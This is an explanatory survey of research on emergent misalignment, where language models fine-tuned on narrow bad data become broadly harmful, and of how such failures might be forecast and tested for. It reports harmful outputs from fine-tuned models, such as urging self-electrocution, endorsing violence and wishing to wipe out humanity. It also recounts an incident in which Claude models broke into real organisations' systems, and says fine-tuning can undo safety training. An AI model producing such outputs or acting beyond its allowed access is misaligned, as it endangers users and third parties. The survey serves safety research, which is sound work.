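Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour in a language model after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025. As Nadaf recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), they took a model already trained to be helpful and harmless, fine-tuned it on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and then asked it questions unrelated to code. Eight of these questions have become a standard test, including what the model would wish for, what it would do as ruler of the world and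 how to make a quick buck.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists some answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o that told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to get cash quickly, or advocated wiping out humanity. Betley and colleagues had another copy of GPT-4o grade each answer from 0 to 100, once for alignment with human values and once for coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, at least 50 for coherence.

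By this rule, 20% of answers to the eight questions were misaligned, compared with 6% of answers to 48 questions the researchers had chosen beforehand. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the researchers picked the eight afterwards because those questions had drawn interesting behaviour from the model. The 6% figure is therefore the better guide to how often the model misbehaved.

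The most informative part of the experiment was a control in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the same insecure code, but with requests that gave it an educational purpose, such as a course on computer security. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. Fine-tuning on secure code did not cause it either, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). So the flawed code was not enough by itself, and the apparent reason for writing it mattered.

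A Bayesian calculation shows how the reason for requesting insecure code could matter. Suppose a malicious programmer would slip an unannounced flaw into code 90% of the time, and a well-meaning one 10% of the time. One flawed example then multiplies the odds that the programmer is malicious by 9. If the user asks for the flaw in order to teach a class, both programmers would supply it, so the example leaves the odds unchanged. The original examples also underspecify the rule to be learned. They fit "write insecure code" and "harm people" equally well, so which one the model learns depends on its prior.

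### What experts expected

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that experts failed to predict the emergent misalignment result in a pre-registered survey taken before it was published. An earlier paper, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, describes the result as highly unexpected to the experts.

This is unusually direct evidence about whether failures can be predicted, because people who knew the field had the chance to foresee one and did not. They had reason to expect a narrow effect, since fine-tuning normally changes how a model does the task at hand and little else. In most of the experiments described so far, we can only ask in hindsight whether an observer could have foreseen the failure.

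However, the survey measured the experts' knowledge as much as the model's behaviour. It shows that the result was hard to foresee with what people knew at the time. Someone with a suitable measurement of the model might have predicted it better, and several groups have since looked for such a measurement. Experts who now know about emergent misalignment would presumably do better on the same survey, so a fair repeat would need a new dataset whose outcome they don't know.

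### Why the broad lesson wins

A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, which Soligo and colleagues call the narrow solution, or to give harmful answers about everything, which they call the general solution. Ordinary fine-tuning produces the general solution, and Soligo and colleagues wanted to know whether the narrow one was impossible for the model or merely less favoured.

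They made the model learn it by adding a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = loss on bad medical advice + λ × KL divergence on other subjects

The KL divergence measures how far the fine-tuned model's predicted probabilities differ from those of the original model. It is zero if they are identical, and λ sets how much any difference adds to the loss. The model can still reduce its loss by giving bad medical advice, but changing its answers on other topics, such as finance, increases the loss.

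In the team's early runs, ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples led to bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. With the penalty, a model could give bad medical advice up to 65% of the time while giving no misaligned answers to the general test questions. Mixing in good advice on other subjects worked much less well. Removing the general misalignment this way took twelve good examples for every bad one, and at that ratio the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

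Since the model could learn either solution, Soligo and colleagues compared the two on three measures:

- **Efficiency** is how low the training loss gets for a given size of change to the model. The researchers scaled each learned change up and down and recorded the loss at every size. The general solution reached a lower loss, typically with a smaller change.
- **Stability** is how slowly the loss rises when noise disturbs the learned change. If x is the change and y is noise at right angles to it, the disturbed version is x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy, and a larger ε means more noise. The loss rose faster for the narrow solution. When the researchers removed the penalty and went on training, the narrow solution also turned back into the general one.
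- **Influence in pretraining** is how much a change matters to the model's predictions on the kind of text it first learned from. The general solution had more influence there.

It may seem odd that the general solution has a lower loss on medical advice, the one subject where both give bad answers. One conjecture is that the narrow rule has to hedge. Suppose that a model in harmful mode gives the harmful answer in the training data a probability of 0.9, and a model in normal mode gives it 0.01. A model with the general rule always uses 0.9, for a loss of −ln 0.9 = 0.105. A model with the narrow rule that is only 95% sure a question counts as medical gives the answer a probability of

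0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.856

and has a loss of 0.156. Critics of this idea reply that language models are very good at recognising medical questions, so they should not need to hedge much.

The comparison explains why training settles on the general solution, provided the model already has a compact way to represent harmfulness in general, but it doesn't explain why the model has one. The model plausibly learned it from pretraining text, where characters who do one kind of harm often do others. Whether good behaviour spreads from narrow training as readily as bad behaviour is a separate question.

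### A persona that was there beforehand

Nadaf looked for such a representation in a model before any harmful fine-tuning. The model was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 14 billion parameters, and the search went as follows:

1. Generate an answer under neutral instructions.
2. Run the model over that answer twice, once after an instruction that describes the speaker as dangerously reckless, and once after an instruction that describes the same speaker as careful.
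3. Subtract one set of activations (the numbers that pass between the model's layers) from the other. The words of the answer are identical, so the difference reflects the description of the speaker.
4. Repeat this for many answers on one subject, and find the four directions that best capture the differences.

Nadaf did this for four unrelated subjects, including code. The sets of directions for different subjects overlapped by 0.513 on average, where 1 means that two sets coincide. The activations have 5,120 dimensions, so random sets would overlap by 4/5,120, or about 0.0008. Nadaf calls the shared part a persona subspace.

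Nadaf used two interventions to test whether certain directions in a model's activations cause misalignment. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the original directions to a model that had never had harmful fine-tuning produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

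The effects are strong, but removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so the experiment doesn't show how to teach a model a narrow behavior without the broad one. It also covers only one model, which had already been instruction-tuned, so the subspace may not come from pretraining alone.

Nadaf also split a fixed amount of bad data across four subjects instead of taking it all from one. The model became more broadly misaligned, and the increase was larger than the variety of the data alone could explain. The marble model described earlier behaves similarly, because marbles from many bags are better evidence about bags in general than the same number from one bag. If bad advice is evidence about the kind of speaker the model should imitate, bad advice on several subjects is stronger evidence that the speaker is bad in general.

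Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute both the persona account and the idea of one shared direction of misalignment. They compared the directions in which fine-tuning on different datasets had moved the same model, Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct. The directions for bad medical advice and risky financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, while those for bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. The model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing the medical-advice direction from it lowered that rate to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction instead raised it to 15.3%.

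Other evidence favours at least some shared machinery. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked attention heads, the components that combine information from different words, by how much they contributed to the misalignment. Three of the top five were in the same places in every fine-tuned model it examined. Nadaf's findings may also be compatible with those of Li and colleagues. Nadaf measured how a model that had not been fine-tuned represents reckless speakers, and Li and colleagues measured how far and in what direction each dataset moved the model. Several datasets could draw on one persona and still change much else in the model.

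A third explanation, which doesn't involve a persona, is that fine-tuning of any kind may wear away a model's safety training and let older habits from pretraining return. Consistent with this, Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better initial alignment lost more of it. But the scores in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* don't look like a simple return to pretraining. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared three stages of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on a harmlessness scale from 0 to 100. On the question about a wish, the pretrained model averaged 89.8, the instruction-tuned model 100, and the model fine-tuned on insecure code 77.8, well below the pretrained model. On a question about gender roles, the averages were 77.7, 100 and 98.8. If fine-tuning had only worn away safety training, the score should have slipped back on the second question too.

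### Two hundred questions about economics

Fine-tuning on harmless examples can also have broad effects. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to 200 questions about economics. One set of answers leaned right, emphasizing free markets and low intervention, another leaned left, and a third was balanced. All the answers were dry and factually defensible, mentioned no parties or politicians, and passed OpenAI's moderation checks.

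The researchers then tested the models with 500 questions on a wide range of topics and had a language model rate the political lean of each answer from 0 to 1. The model trained on right-leaning economics moved 0.186 to the right on average across other subjects, and the one trained on left-leaning economics moved 0.168 to the left. The shifts appeared in answers about criminal justice and the environment, and also about everyday matters such as holidays and food. Answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely moved.

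More strangely, the training also changed how the models chose between physical directions, such as turning left or right at a fork in the road. The original model chose the "right" option (right, clockwise, starboard or east) 47% of the time, the right-trained model 54% and the left-trained model 42%. Training on the balanced answers also moved the model somewhat to the right of where it had started, so even a dataset intended to be neutral did not produce a neutral result.

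The main shift went in the same direction when three other language models judged the answers, and it also appeared in forced-choice questions that needed no judge. Its size is less certain. On an outside test based on opinion surveys, a score for partisan lean moved only from 0.05 to 0.01 with right-leaning training and to 0.07 with left-leaning training. In Gemma-3 12B, a smaller open model, the average shifts were 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. Graham and colleagues chose the test subjects by hand, so they could find shifts only in subjects they thought to test.

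This study is especially relevant to forecasting because the researchers tried to preview the effects of fine-tuning a model without fine-tuning it. They put five of the training examples into the original model's prompt and asked the same test questions. On economics, the prompt reproduced most of the shift. On other subjects it usually shifted answers in the same direction as fine-tuning but by less, and on some it produced no shift where fine-tuning later produced a substantial one. Fine-tuned models also gave extreme answers that prompting did not elicit, including racial claims about IQ from right-trained models and support for political violence from left-trained ones.

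The preview helps with mild shifts, but it produced no broad misalignment with Betley's insecure code, the case that surprised experts. Graham and colleagues regard this as the correct outcome, since a few examples in a prompt can't override safety training. However, a developer looking for a warning would have been falsely reassured.

### How repeatable the effect is

Researchers disagree about how reliably emergent misalignment occurs. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, with two random seeds each. They also fine-tuned each model on secure code and counted misalignment only if the insecure version did significantly worse. The effect appeared with both seeds in only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which are among the largest. In three others it appeared with only one seed. For Llama-3.1-70B, the gap on a ten-point scale was 0.99 with one seed, which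 was not significant, and 2.06 with the other.

By contrast, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that emergent misalignment occurs robustly in three model families and in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

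Much of this conflict comes from the training data. The second group of results came from new datasets designed to produce the effect more reliably, such as risky financial advice. When Schreiber and Goldstein switched from insecure code to reckless medical advice, all 12 of their models became misaligned. The format of the data also matters. Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. Changing the format reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average, and they conclude that the advice format has the stronger effect.

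Fine-tuning on bad advice produces misalignment most repeatably, but the result is less surprising than misalignment from insecure code. Many test questions concern harm to people, as does reckless medical advice, so a model trained on that advice has generalised less far when it gives misaligned answers to them than a model trained only on code.

Early stopping gave a similar contrast. Schreiber and Goldstein saved each model about every five steps and looked for the last safe version, meaning the last one that was not significantly worse than its secure-code twin. With insecure code, seven combinations of model and seed became misaligned. In five of them, the last safe version had already learned at least 90% of the coding task, and the average over all seven was 93%. With medical advice, no safe version had learned that much. A safe version may still have been worse than its twin, because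 the test could have missed a difference.

GPT-4o's developers don't offer customers the intermediate versions, so Schreiber and Goldstein lowered the learning rate instead. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. Emergent misalignment thus depends on the length of training and the learning rate, as well as on the prior and the examples.

Changing only the learning schedule seems to matter much less. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice with several learning schedules, looking for a run that learned the advice as well as the others but behaved better elsewhere. On 24 questions, runs with a similar or lower loss differed by as much as 17 points out of 100, but on sets of 200 or more questions the largest gap was about 4 points. The apparent differences came mostly from having too few questions. For this model and dataset,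 the broad effect looks fairly repeatable.

Even the original control doesn't always work. When Nadaf fine-tuned the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on Betley's two datasets, insecure code led to between 1.8% and 5.2% misaligned answers, and the educational version to between 4.5% and 8.0%. The defining result in GPT-4o was that insecure code produced more misaligned answers than the educational version, but in Qwen that difference was absent and, if anything, reversed.

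### Datasets, judges and thresholds

The studies also differ in what they count as misaligned:

| Study | Training data | Test | Judge | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betley and colleagues | Insecure code | 8 selected questions, 48 fixed beforehand | GPT-4o | Share of answers below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | Insecure code, medical advice | 240 sentences to complete | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gap in average score between insecure and secure training (for code) |
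| Zhang and colleagues | Code, several kinds of advice | 24, 320 and 1,414 questions | Three GPT models | Average score for harmlessness |
| Li and colleagues | Code, several kinds of advice | 822 chatbot prompts | GPT-5.4 | Average score for harm |
| Domingues and colleagues | 13 datasets | 3,202 items on eight behaviours | GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B | Rise in each behaviour since before fine-tuning |

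Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested how much the grading method affects the measured rate of misalignment. For the same answers, the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and on whether a score exactly at the threshold counted. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on two odd but harmless datasets. The model gave misaligned answers 5.9% of the time after training on unpopular tastes in art and similar subjects, and 4.5% of the time after training on toilet-themed text. A rate of around 5% may therefore show only that fine-tuning on unusual text has disturbed the model.

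Domingues and colleagues avoided some of these problems by comparing each model with its earlier self. For each behaviour, such as deception or discrimination, they calculated

(rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

so a model that goes from 50% to 70% has used up 0.4 of the room it had to get worse. Averaged over 13 datasets, the eight models they tested ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. The near-zero result may partly reflect the method of fine-tuning, which left much of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual architecture untouched. Ministral's high score may include some general damage, since it also lost 6.7 points on tests of ability.

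Domingues and colleagues found no clear link with model size, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein had earlier found a correlation of 0.67 between size and misalignment from insecure code. But that correlation depends on models with more than 200 billion parameters, and the largest model Domingues and colleagues tested had 70 billion. They also trained each combination with only one seed, so their results don't show whether retraining would give the same ranking.

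Someone who correctly forecast a fine-tuned model's average rate on Betley's eight questions could still be wrong about how the model would behave. Fine-tuning on insecure code produced an average rate of 0.00 on those questions, yet discrimination rose by 0.18 on the new scale. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

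Flaws in the training data can also produce a false result. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. Just 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment caused by the first round, and the second round of risky advice had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and after the researchers matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again. Anyone relying on the first result would have wrongly predicted that the model would stay aligned.

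### Explaining a result and predicting it

A correct explanation of emergent misalignment may not help anyone forecast the next case, because a forecast has to rely on what is available before fine-tuning. Soligo and colleagues had to train both the narrow and the general solution before they could compare them, and by then anyone could have tested the model directly.

Zhang and colleagues come partway towards this. They tested whether a model's activations before narrow fine-tuning contain information about its answers afterwards:

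1. Feed each test question to the original model and record its activations as a list of numbers, a.
2. Choose 150 random directions. For each direction d, calculate (a · d)², which measures how strongly the activations point along it.
3. Fine-tune the model on insecure code or risky financial advice, generate 50 or 100 answers to each question, and average their harmlessness scores.
4. Use some of the questions to fit a lasso regression, a linear formula that ignores unhelpful inputs, from the 150 numbers to the average score.
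5. Test the formula on the remaining questions.

They report the result as a cross-validated R², which is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the mean)

An R² of 0 means the formula predicts no better than guessing the average score for every question, and 1 means it is always right. The values ranged from 0.39 to 0.52 for financial advice and from 0.22 to 0.38 for insecure code. In the best case, the typical error fell from 24.1 points to 16.4 on the 100-point scale. Shuffling the scores among the questions removed the effect, so the method alone did not produce it.

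Someone who has already fine-tuned a model and tested it on a few hundred questions could use such a formula to pick out other questions of the same kind that are likely to get harmful answers. A developer can't use it to predict whether a new dataset will cause misalignment, because step 4 needs scores from the fine-tuned model. It also doesn't predict any single answer, since the scores are averages over many answers.

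Part of the formula's success may also have little to do with emergent misalignment. The formula predicts the final score rather than how much fine-tuning changed it, and some questions draw harmful answers from almost any model. On the larger question sets, the scores of the pretrained and fine-tuned models had an average correlation of about 0.3. The prediction experiments used only two closely related Qwen models and did not test whether a formula fitted to one dataset works for another.

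Nadaf's measurement needs less information from the finished model. It calculates whether the first step of fine-tuning makes prepared harmful answers more probable relative to harmless ones. Across groups of prompts, the result correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the change that training later produced. But it mostly identified prompts whose answers are easy to shift in general. The educational code also raised the relative probability of harmful answers on average, and the measurement didn't correctly predict which dataset would produce more misaligned answers.

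Li and colleagues offer the closest thing to a real forecast. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each test prompt lay from the training prompts:

distance = 1 − cos(a, μ)

where a is the original model's activation for the prompt and μ is the average activation for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the nearer prompts tended to get more harmful answers. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73. The original models showed almost no such pattern, at −0.07, so the distance says something about the effect of fine-tuning.

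This forecast ranks prompts by risk but doesn't predict how harmful the answers will be. The correlation uses averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which hide differences within each group, and it comes from the model layer that gave the best result. For the three advice datasets, nearer prompts were also more open-ended, which leaves the model more freedom to give a harmful answer. Open-endedness can't explain the pattern for insecure code, where open-ended prompts were not noticeably nearer.

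Distance failed to predict how harm scores changed when a question's wording changed but its meaning did not. Li and colleagues made 200 variations of each of Betley's eight questions by adding one or a few random tokens to the end. The average harm score for the same question varied by 51 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. In the three models where they tested it, distance had almost no correlation with these changes (−0.06 to −0.12). A direction fitted to the fine-tuned models' scores on other prompts correlated better (0.53 to 0.75), but like Zhang and colleagues' formula, it is available only after the model has been trained and tested.

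## Forecasting failures and testing for safety

A model's activations before fine-tuning can help rank prompts by risk, but they don't show how often the model will fail. Developers mostly estimate the failure rate by testing. A test covers only the kinds of input the testers sampled, and a handful of new examples can change a few-shot learner's behaviour after the test.

### What a clean test shows

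Suppose a model fails on a share p of inputs, and testers draw n inputs independently. The chance that the model passes on all of them is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A hundred trials without a failure give a bound of about 3%, and 3,000 give 0.1%. At a 0.1% failure rate, a model that handles a million requests a day fails 1,000 times a day. Lowering the bound to one in 100 million would take 300 million trials without a failure.

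The trials also have to be independent. If testers write 300 scenarios and reword each one ten times, and the model always treats the ten versions alike, the testers have only 300 independent trials and a bound of 1%.

The bound applies only to inputs from the same source as the test inputs. If no kind of input is more than k times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most k times the test rate. With k = 10, the 0.1% bound from 3,000 clean trials becomes 1% in use. If people use the model on a kind of input that the test left out, the test gives no bound on the failure rate for that kind.

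Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much a failure rate depends on which transcripts are counted. In four cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic found three of these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access, a rate of one in 47,000. It later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found four incidents in all, or one in 120 million.

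A random sample of 3,000 transcripts from the smaller set would have had about a 6% chance of including one of the three incidents. For the larger set, the chance of including any of the four would have been about one in 40,000. Neither rate predicts what would happen if the same mistake were common, because all four incidents came from one partner's misconfigured tests.

### Testing a model that people will adapt

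A few-shot system's behavior depends on both its inputs and the examples used to adapt it. The examples may be in a prompt or a fine-tuning dataset, and customers often choose them after the developer has finished testing. GPT-4o would have passed many safety tests before Betley and colleagues fine-tuned it on insecure code, but those results would have been little help in predicting how the fine-tuned copy would behave.

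Testers therefore have to sample adaptations as well as inputs. Suppose 1% of the example sets people use make a model fail half the time and the rest cause no failures, so the overall failure rate is 0.5%. The table shows how likely 3,000 trials are to produce no failures, depending on how testers divide them among example sets.

| Example sets tested | Inputs for each set | Chance of seeing no failures |
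|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 99% |
| 30 | 100 | 74% |
| 300 | 10 | 5% |
| 3,000 | 1 | Less than one in a million |

With a single example set, the testers would probably see no failures and report a bound of 0.1%, a fifth of the true rate. That bound would be correct for the example set they tested but too low for the whole system. For the same reason, people learn more about bags in general by drawing marbles from many bags than from one.

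If m randomly chosen adaptations are all safe, the 95% upper bound on the share of dangerous ones is about 3/m, provided that each one is tested thoroughly enough to expose a problem. Getting this bound below 1% takes 300 adaptations. This adds almost no work for a prompted model, since each trial can use a new set of examples. A fine-tuned model would need 300 training runs, far more than was practical for most of the fine-tuning studies described earlier.

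Random sampling also assumes that nobody is trying to cause a failure. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that further fine-tuning can easily undo a model's safety training. If customers can supply their own examples, testers also need to search for the worst ones. A search that finds no failures doesn't give a bound like 3/m, because the testers did not draw their attempts at random from what an attacker might do.

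Testers should also ask about subjects the examples don't cover, and they should question the adapted model itself, because Graham and colleagues' five-example preview missed the effects of insecure code.

### The safety case for learning from few examples

Despite these difficulties, some safety researchers hope for models that need fewer examples, partly because people can check a small dataset more carefully. With 500 hours, reviewers can spend five hours on each of 100 examples but only 18 seconds on each of 100,000.

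Another reason comes from Paul Christiano's *Better priors as a safety problem*, which argues that fitting a neural network implicitly uses a "wrong" prior. He argues that this makes networks need more data and generalise in ways that people would not endorse, which he considers a safety problem. If both faults have the same cause, a better prior would reduce both. A model that learned what "harm" means from a few examples, as a person might, could have a less fragile concept than one that pieced it together from thousands of special cases.

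One weakness in the argument about checking is that reviewers see the examples but not the prior the model uses to interpret them. The politically slanted economics answers, for example, passed OpenAI's moderation checks. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi (2026) for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, the researcher Owain Evans discussed a harmful case in which the training data would have passed even a very thorough safety audit. Spending five hours reviewing each example doesn't help if no single example is at fault. Each example also has more influence in a small dataset, so a missed mistake does more damage.

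A small dataset can also favour a simple rule over the intended one, even when the intended rule fits better. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe this with a result from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that covers neural networks. Suppose the intended rule has a lower average loss by d per example but is more complex by c, on the theory's own scale of complexity. After n examples, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the simple rule is roughly

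c × ln(n) − d × n

With c = 10 and d = 0.01, the learner favors the simple rule until it has seen about 9,100 examples. The expression is 45 at 100 examples, an overwhelming preference for the simple rule, and −885 at 100,000. The formula is an approximation for large n, and it describes an ideal Bayesian learner, not ordinary training. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite experiments in which small transformers similarly moved from a simpler solution to a more complex one.

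Sample efficiency therefore helps with safety only if the prior already makes the intended rule easy to learn, in which case c is small or negative and a few examples are enough. Otherwise, a developer who collects only a few examples may stop well before the model switches to the intended rule.

### Whether good values carry over to new situations

Even a model that has learned the right concept might stop acting on it. Some researchers expect a model's abilities to carry over to unfamiliar situations better than its alignment, meaning that it tries to do what people want. They accept that training favours simple rules but think this mainly helps ability, because contact with the world corrects mistakes of fact and reasoning.

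Suppose a model has wrongly learned to start the answer to every logarithm problem with a 2. If it uses such an answer to design a bridge, the bridge will fail in simulation, and a capable model can trace the error and stop relying on the habit. Now suppose that training meant to make a model kind has also made it want people to depend on it. This desire doesn't cause any calculation to fail, and the model can judge the desire only by the values it already has, which include the desire itself.

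The same researchers argue that mistakes in training do less harm when the goal is ability than when it is a trait like kindness. A badly designed exercise in mathematics or coding still tends to teach some general skill, but one in kindness may teach flattery if the people rating the answers like to be flattered. On this view, reducing the number of examples a model needs doesn't solve the main problem, which is that the examples reward something slightly different from what their designers wanted.

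Beren Millidge argues the opposite in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). Reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, are often just a small addition to a large model, sometimes a single layer, and they still work well. To him, this suggests that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about. He also points to mathematics, where checking a proof is generally easier than finding one, and to young children, who know what they want long before they can get it. In his view, people seldom mistake a bad situation for a good one, and their problems come mostly from not knowing what they want or not being able to achieve it.

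Millidge adds that a system unsure about values can cautiously treat anything unclear as bad, whereas acting effectively under uncertainty takes much more precision. People also discuss their values constantly, so a model learns a great deal about them from ordinary text.

Much of this disagreement arises because Millidge's evidence mostly concerns whether a model can recognise what people value, while the sceptics are asking whether it will act accordingly. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, GPT-4o, acting as the judge, could tell that the answers of its fine-tuned copy were harmful. The judge had not gone through the harmful fine-tuning, so this doesn't show that the copy could still recognise the harm. It does show that one model's ability to recognise harmful answers doesn't ensure that a closely related model will avoid giving them.

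Judges also have limits. Gupta and colleagues found that measured misalignment rates varied with the choice of judge and scoring rule. Millidge warns that a reward model may have flaws that a more powerful model could find and exploit if it were trained directly to maximize the reward model's scores. He also says that he does not fully understand how to instil values in an agent.

The sceptics' argument also has gaps. One participant in the online discussion *Will Capabilities Generalise More?* points out that the feedback that matters is whatever the designers use to notice problems. Complaints about a manipulative chatbot are an outside signal about its values, much as a bridge failure is an outside signal about the mathematics used to design the bridge. But this feedback works only while people can see the problem and can still correct it.

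Feedback from the world doesn't correct every mistake of ability either. The network that Vafa and colleagues trained on planetary orbits later predicted nonsensical forces and had no way to check them. The sceptics' claim is strongest for agents that act, see the results and try again. A classifier that labels X-rays without seeing the results can repeat an error of fact for as long as it would an error of values.

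Millidge's position is more convincing about models' moral judgement, but the sceptics are more convincing about conduct. Testers can therefore use a model's moral judgements to help monitor other models, but should not take good answers to ethical questions as evidence of what the model will do.

### Writing the prior down in words

If nobody can read a learned prior, one remedy is to replace it with a human prior. Christiano proposed this in 2020 as "learning the prior". Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with him at OpenAI, explained a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*.

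Her example is a classifier for dog breeds. In the labelled photographs, every husky is standing on snow. In the photographs that need labels, some are on grass. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a husky is a picture with white pixels in the lower half" fit the labelled photographs equally well, and a neural network might learn either. People find the second rule absurd. The method uses their judgement as follows:

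1. Write candidate instructions, z, for labelling the photographs.
2. Ask people how plausible various instructions are, and train a model to imitate their answers. This gives log P(z), the human prior.
3. Show people labelled photographs with the instructions, ask how likely each label is if the instructions are right, and train a model to imitate those answers too.
4. Search for the instructions z* that maximise log P(z) + Σ log P(label | photograph, z), where the sum runs over the labelled photographs. Keep collecting human judgements on new candidates during the search, so that the imitating models stay on familiar ground.
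5. Give z* to people, have them label a sample of the new photographs with it, and train a final model on those labels.

If people consider the wolf rule 2,000 times as plausible as the snow rule, it stays 2,000 times as plausible however many huskies on snow the dataset contains. People generalise from snow to grass, using instructions they can read and reject. The final model doesn't have to, because it trains on photographs from the new source, including some on grass. If z could represent a probability distribution over rules instead of a single rule, the result would equal a full Bayesian update of the human prior.

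People could simply learn the dog breeds in the husky example, but Barnes has in mind models that know far more than their overseers. Developers can train such a model only on questions whose answers people can check. On other questions, it may give the answer a person would give, even if it knows a better one. The hope is that z* would give overseers the model's knowledge in a form they can use.

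Barnes calls the scheme more of a research proposal than an algorithm. Much of the difficulty lies in what z should be:

- Text is readable, but a text that held everything a vision model knows would be extremely long. Some knowledge, such as how proteins fold, may not go into words at all. Searching through long texts is also hard, because there is no gradient to follow.
- A neural network with written notes on its parts could hold more, and people could leave some parts as black boxes. But the notes might be false. A part that detects snow would fit the training data just as well with the label "husky detector". People would have to notice that it fires without any sign of ears, tail or fur.

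Barnes hopes other AI systems could help people get through a very long z, though those systems would have to be trustworthy. The method would make a model's assumptions easier to read, and so its behaviour easier to forecast, but where people's intuitions are wrong, the model would be wrong in the same way.

### Estimating failures from a model's structure

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot assure safety because of underspecification, which means that networks that match on the training data can still compute their answers in different ways. For example, the 100 copies of BERT had matching scores on ordinary sentences but not on unusual ones.

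That case also shows the limit of the argument, because a test did separate the copies. McCoy and colleagues suspected that the models used a shortcut and wrote sentences on which the shortcut fails. Testing can distinguish models that match on the training data if someone guesses where they differ. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues want a theory of how data shape a network's internal structure, so that safety doesn't depend on such guesses. They compare the field today to early steam engineering, which relied on trial and error until higher pressures made accidents common enough to require a science of heat. They acknowledge that critics think such understanding may be unnecessary or out of reach.

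ARC is working on a more specific version of this idea, which one of its researchers describes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). ARC aims to use a model's weights to calculate how often the model will fail, without having to observe a failure in a sample. A toy case shows why this could work. Suppose a model adds up 100 independent inputs, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and fails if the total exceeds 50. The total has a standard deviation of 10, so the failure rate is the chance that the total is more than five standard deviations above the mean, which is about one in 3.5 million. This rate can be calculated directly from the model's formula, while a test with no failures would need over 10 million trials to establish a bound that low.

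Real networks aren't so simple, and ARC's plan for them has four stages:

1. Watch the network during training and record each piece of structure as it forms.
2. Use this record to improve a formula that estimates the network's behaviour from its weights.
3. Combine the formula with a description of the inputs the model will meet, to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure.
4. Train the model until that estimate is acceptably low.

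The estimates have to be "mechanistic", which for ARC means made without assuming that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. ARC's example is estimating the average score of the numbers below 2³⁰ (about a billion), where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. If you check 1,000 numbers and their scores add up to 40, a sampler divides 40 by 1,000 and estimates 0.04. A mechanistic estimator starts from the presumption that the scores average zero and are unrelated to one another, so the 1,000 scores give no information about the rest. It divides 40 by 2³⁰ and gets about 0.00000004.

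The second estimate depends on the scores being unrelated. If they are related, it could be badly wrong, but ARC hopes that whoever finds the relationship could add it to the formula. The method resembles a strong prior in depending on an assumption, and a strong prior does better than the data alone when it is right.

ARC has a formula that estimates the average output of one basic type of network more efficiently than sampling does. The formula works on average over networks with random weights, but the networks that matter are trained. For trained networks, ARC needs the record of structure from the first stage, and it does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example. It also lacks a finished method for realistic inputs and has given little recent thought to defining good behaviour.

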